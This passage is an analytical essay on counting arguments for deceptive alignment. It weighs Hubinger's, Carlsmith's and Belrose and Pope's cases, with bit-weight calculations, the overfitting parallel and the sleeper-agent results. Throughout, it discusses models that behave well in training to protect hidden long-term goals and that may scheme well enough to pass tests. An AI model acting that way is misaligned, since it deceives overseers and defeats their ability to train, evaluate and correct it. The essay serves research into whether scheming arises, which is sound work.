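Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* applies similar reasoning to trained models. He calls a model deceptively aligned if it looks aligned in training because it is trying to look that way for instrumental reasons. He compares three kinds of model that behave well in training. A "Christ" has exactly the goal its designers wanted, a "Martin Luther" refers to a description of that goal, and a "Pascal", the deceptively aligned kind, behaves well as a means to its own goal. There is essentially one Christ and there are several Luthers, but there are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal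 can have any goal. Specifying some Pascal should therefore take fewer bits than specifying a Christ or a Luther.

Joe Carlsmith gave an informal version in a long report on scheming in 2023. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the essay by Belrose and Pope, quotes what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
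2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as they reach beyond the current episode (the stretch of activity that training scores).
3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more trust in a weaker version of the argument, which he calls hazy. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this reasoning isn't especially principled. He also assumes that the model pursues goals and that developers have trained it on long, varied tasks.

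Hubinger's formal version counts strings of bits, as Solomonoff induction does. Suppose coin flips determine the bits of a program, and the program turns out to be a capable model. The bits that encode its knowledge of the world and its ability to plan are the same whether or not it is a schemer, so they don't affect the comparison. An aligned model needs particular bits to specify its goal, but the bits that specify a schemer's goal can encode almost any long-term goal.

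For the sake of argument, Hubinger assumed that the simplest aligned goal is simpler than the simplest goal that leads to deception, so that schemers would be favoured only because more goals lead to deception. Suppose the aligned goal takes 20 bits, which gives it a weight of about one in a million. Suppose also that long-term goals take 30 bits and that one in 1,000 of the 30-bit strings specifies such a goal. About a million strings then specify long-term goals, and their total weight is about 1/1,000, or about 1,000 times that of the aligned goal.

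A schemer may also need extra instructions for working out what training rewards and deciding to go along with it. If s is the length of these instructions, a is the length of the aligned goal and f is the share of goal strings that would motivate scheming, then

weight of schemers ÷ weight of aligned models = f × 2^(a − s)

With a = 20 and f = 1/1,000, the ratio is about 1,000 if s is 0, but if s is 15 bits, the aligned model is ahead by a factor of about 31. The conclusion depends on a difference between two lengths that nobody has measured.

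A commenter objected that Hubinger had allowed for only one goal that gets high reward without scheming. A model's knowledge of the world might contain many quantities that track reward almost perfectly, and each could serve as a goal. A model with such a goal wouldn't be perfectly aligned, but it might not be deceptive either. If these goals also made up one in 1,000 of the strings, schemers would lose their advantage. Hubinger agreed that the single aligned goal was a simplification.

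The same commenter suggested a better reason to expect many schemers. To do well in training, a network has to make many long-range predictions, any of which could become a goal, but it needs only one computation that closely tracks reward. Goals built from what the network already represents would then more often be long-term. This claim is about what trained networks contain, so researchers could test it, at least in principle.

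### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument has an unsound form, because the same reasoning would lead us to expect SGD to find networks that overfit. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more networks that overfit. Their example of four-digit addition shows that the prediction is false. They also note that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that wider networks, which can compute more functions, generalise worse.

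Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but don't generalise, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why trained networks generalise. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks during training for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks labelled almost all the training examples correctly but had a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. The bad networks were often close to the good ones in weight space. SGD avoids these bad solutions, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of the weight settings they occupy.

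Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat every orientation of a die as equally likely, it should often come to rest on a corner, which almost never happens. If we divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

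Carlsmith replied with his own example, a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others. If all you know is that Bob went to a restaurant there, you should assign a high probability to him having gone to a Chinese one, even though you don't believe he chose at random. Carlsmith also thinks that someone who didn't yet know how SGD behaves should have taken overfitting seriously until experiments ruled it out. The restaurant example is convincing because restaurants are natural units and we know how people use them, but it's much less clear what the corresponding unit is for goals.

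A defender of the counting argument could argue that we should count goals rather than behaviours, because goals cause behaviour. Belrose and Pope discuss, but don't accept, a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer that indifference applies only to the variables that explain the others. If a network had a separate slot for its goal and a general planner that worked towards whatever goal was in it, Huemer's rule would allow us to count goals but not behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such slots. A planner that can work towards any goal has to store information that is useless for its current one, and networks trained for particular tasks can do without it. In their view, networks learn many habits that depend on context, and people then describe some of the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

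This also matters for Hubinger's version, because his free bits are the contents of such a slot. If a goal is spread across many habits that also produce the training behaviour, few of its bits are free. But one commenter pointed out that some humans seem to have long-term goals that a change in the brain could replace, so an argument that AI systems won't have such goals should explain why it doesn't apply to people.

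Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their case against counting functions is strong, but it only removes a reason to expect scheming, which isn't enough to support a number that low. To rule scheming out, they rely on a few brief claims about inductive bias. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. This is reasonable, but a sign that is subtle in the raw text may correspond to a large change in the features that a trained network computes from it.

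### Functions or algorithms?

Hubinger replied in the comments that the essay didn't address the counting arguments he believes in. He said he had never meant to count functions, which he considers a mistake. In his view, one has to count algorithms, including all the different ways of implementing the same function.

He illustrated the difference with points on a straight line. By the argument from unread bits, many programs compute the line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it and countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Suppose the line takes 50 bits, and memorising takes 30 bits for a lookup routine plus 10 bits for each of 100 points, or 1,030 bits. Programs that start with the line have a share of 2⁻⁵⁰. Programs that start with the table have a combined share of 2^−1,030, however many functions they compute on other inputs, so the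 prior predicts generalisation.

With 200 points, the table would need 1,000 more bits, but the line would still take 50. A schemer works out the right answers as an aligned model does, so its extra instructions needn't get longer as the training set grows. Hubinger is therefore right that the parallel between overfitting and scheming fails on a program prior, and the failure of the argument for overfitting doesn't by itself refute his version of the argument for scheming.

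He went too far in saying that the essay's reasoning matched no well-defined mathematical object. Another commenter pointed out that Belrose and Pope had made a precise claim, that SGD doesn't sample uniformly from the functions that a network can represent and that fit the training data. That claim is true. In his strict argument, Carlsmith writes of "more" schemers without saying what he is counting, so it is easy to read the argument as relying on a count of those functions.

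Belrose thought the version with bit strings was even worse. Solomonoff induction is physically unrealisable and gradient descent works very differently, so she saw no reason to apply conclusions about one to the other.

Hubinger granted that Solomonoff induction is wrong in many ways as a model of networks, but he used it because it is simple and captures some facts about how networks generalise. He advised replacing it with whichever prior is closest to deep learning among those that people can still reason about. He added that one can easily change the formalism so that all the algorithms have a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example. The argument from unread bits is an example for programs, but extending it to circuits remains one of Hänni's open problems.

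Belrose then named a candidate for the closest usable prior, the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. One could add the tangent kernel to imitate training, and perhaps corrections for finite width. Hubinger said this was exactly the kind of counting argument he likes, but warned that it is very hard to get from such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception. Belrose told him to make the argument in those terms and said she had never seen anyone do so, and nobody in the exchange did.

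They also disagreed about what an algorithm is. Belrose suspected that Hubinger's argument assumes that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements, that this algorithm is something like a Boolean circuit or a Turing machine, and that we can count such algorithms separately from both the network and its function. She rejects all three assumptions. Counting weight settings avoids them, and Hubinger accepts that way of counting. But Belrose pointed out that the claim that more settings correspond to schemers than to aligned models is then empirical and could easily be false.

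### Later discussion

A later reviewer of the essay asked what counting goals adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. In the same way, the intended goal of training might be much more probable than the many alternatives.

Steven Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are two versions of the same argument. As in the free-bits argument, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and if the specification stops there, whatever random bits come next become the goal. Byrnes added that most programs can't deceive anyone effectively, but that this is irrelevant if we already assume the AI is powerful enough to do so.

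The reviewer also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a learner played a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. Byrnes replied that the game-playing network couldn't scheme. A capable schemer would collect the coin in every training episode, whatever it wanted, so no amount of varied training would expose it. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case that worries him, though he accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming is already ruled out for other reasons.

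In May 2026, a post used Bertrand's paradox to start a new discussion of counting arguments. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. All three methods seem fair, so the problem has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. According to the post, "most possible goals are dangerous" likewise has no definite meaning until someone specifies how training draws a goal.

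One commenter replied that the choice hardly matters, because goals compatible with human survival would be rare in almost any space of goals that didn't have them built in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and offered an analogy from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a lump of brain. Yet legs are common among real animals at least that intelligent, because evolution selected for them.

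The analogy shows that a property can be very rare in a space but common among the results of a selection process. It doesn't show that training selects for safe goals as reliably as evolution selected for legs, and the author says nobody knows how hard it is to build a process that does. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, which gets weaker the further the space is from how developers train AI systems. It seems fairest to read the hazy argument the same way, as a reason to investigate scheming but not a basis for estimating its probability.

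### The arguments at each step

The malign-prior argument fails at step 1, where the learner's resources become limited, because a network is too small to simulate a universe. A mild penalty on running time alone might not remove the beings' advantage. If simulating their universe takes 10¹²⁰ operations, the prior of Filan and colleagues penalises this by only about 400 bits, and an honest program that simulates our own universe gets a similar penalty. But a network's limited size rules out both simulations. It has to use a simpler model of its data, with no room for a civilisation. It may have room for a single reasoning agent, but the argument for such an agent is a different one, and Christiano's premises about universes don't support it. One commenter on the essay denied that arguments about scheming in real models had ever relied on simulated universes.

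The argument about the smallest circuit already assumes limited resources, so step 1 does not weaken it. The counting argument depends heavily on how strongly the prior penalizes computation. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he suspects that this matters very little. If scheming adds 1% to the running time, the prior of Filan and colleagues penalizes it by about 0.014 bits, and he is right. But if it adds 1,000 gates, the circuit prior divides a circuit's weight by more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, unless a simpler goal saves as many gates elsewhere.

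None of the arguments has evidence for step 2, which replaces programs or circuits with random weights. The sampling experiments support Hubinger's general claim that one shouldn't count functions, but they didn't include any networks that could plan, let alone scheme. The free-bits argument requires a network to have weights that determine its long-term goal and can vary widely without changing its behaviour in training. Nobody has shown that networks have such weights, or compared the extra volume in weight space they would give schemers with the precision that a schemer's other weights would need.

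The calculation that Belrose asked for wouldn't easily fill this gap. One could use a Gaussian process to calculate how likely a network is to answer the training questions correctly and then misbehave on some list of other inputs, but that wouldn't distinguish a schemer from a network that makes mistakes on those inputs. Features also stay effectively random in the Gaussian process limit, so it is a poor model of any network that has learned to plan.

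Step 3, from Bayesian sampling to gradient descent, could strengthen or weaken the case for expecting scheming. As the hidden-subset problem shows, training can miss a simple solution if there is no useful path to it. This could happen with scheming, because a network may gain nothing from machinery for scheming that it can't yet use. But a network might also first acquire a long-term goal that happens to be useful in training, and later understand enough about training to protect that goal by behaving well. Changing the goal would then do little to reduce the loss, so gradient descent might leave it in place. Both outcomes are plausible, and a prior over finished networks doesn't determine which is more common.

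Hubinger's best evidence on this step comes from "sleeper agents", language models that he and his colleagues trained to behave badly when a certain cue appeared. Later safety training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. He takes this as strong evidence against the idea that training naturally removes deception. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, and that deception a model develops in pursuit of its own goal might respond differently to safety training. The experiment is relevant to whether scheming would last once it existed, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

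Step 4 requires comparing the total weight of the schemers with that of everything else that fits. Hubinger's 2019 construction doesn't provide this comparison, because a deceptive circuit for one specially chosen task doesn't show how much weight deceptive circuits have for ordinary tasks. A change of 15 bits was enough to reverse the counting argument's conclusion, and using a different universal machine can easily cause a change of that size. Carlsmith's hazy argument avoids the problem by not claiming a ratio, but it then neither depends on the ideal learners nor is supported by them.

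Deceptive behaviour that researchers measured in models from 2025 and 2026 can't settle these arguments. A model may deceive because its training text contained deception, because training rewarded deception, or because the test prompted it, and none of these explanations involves the prior. A model that doesn't deceive may be aligned, incapable of scheming, or scheming well enough to pass the test. A test of the prior would have to keep the data and rewards fixed, change the architecture or the scale of the starting weights, and compare how often training produces schemers. It would also need a way to recognise schemers.
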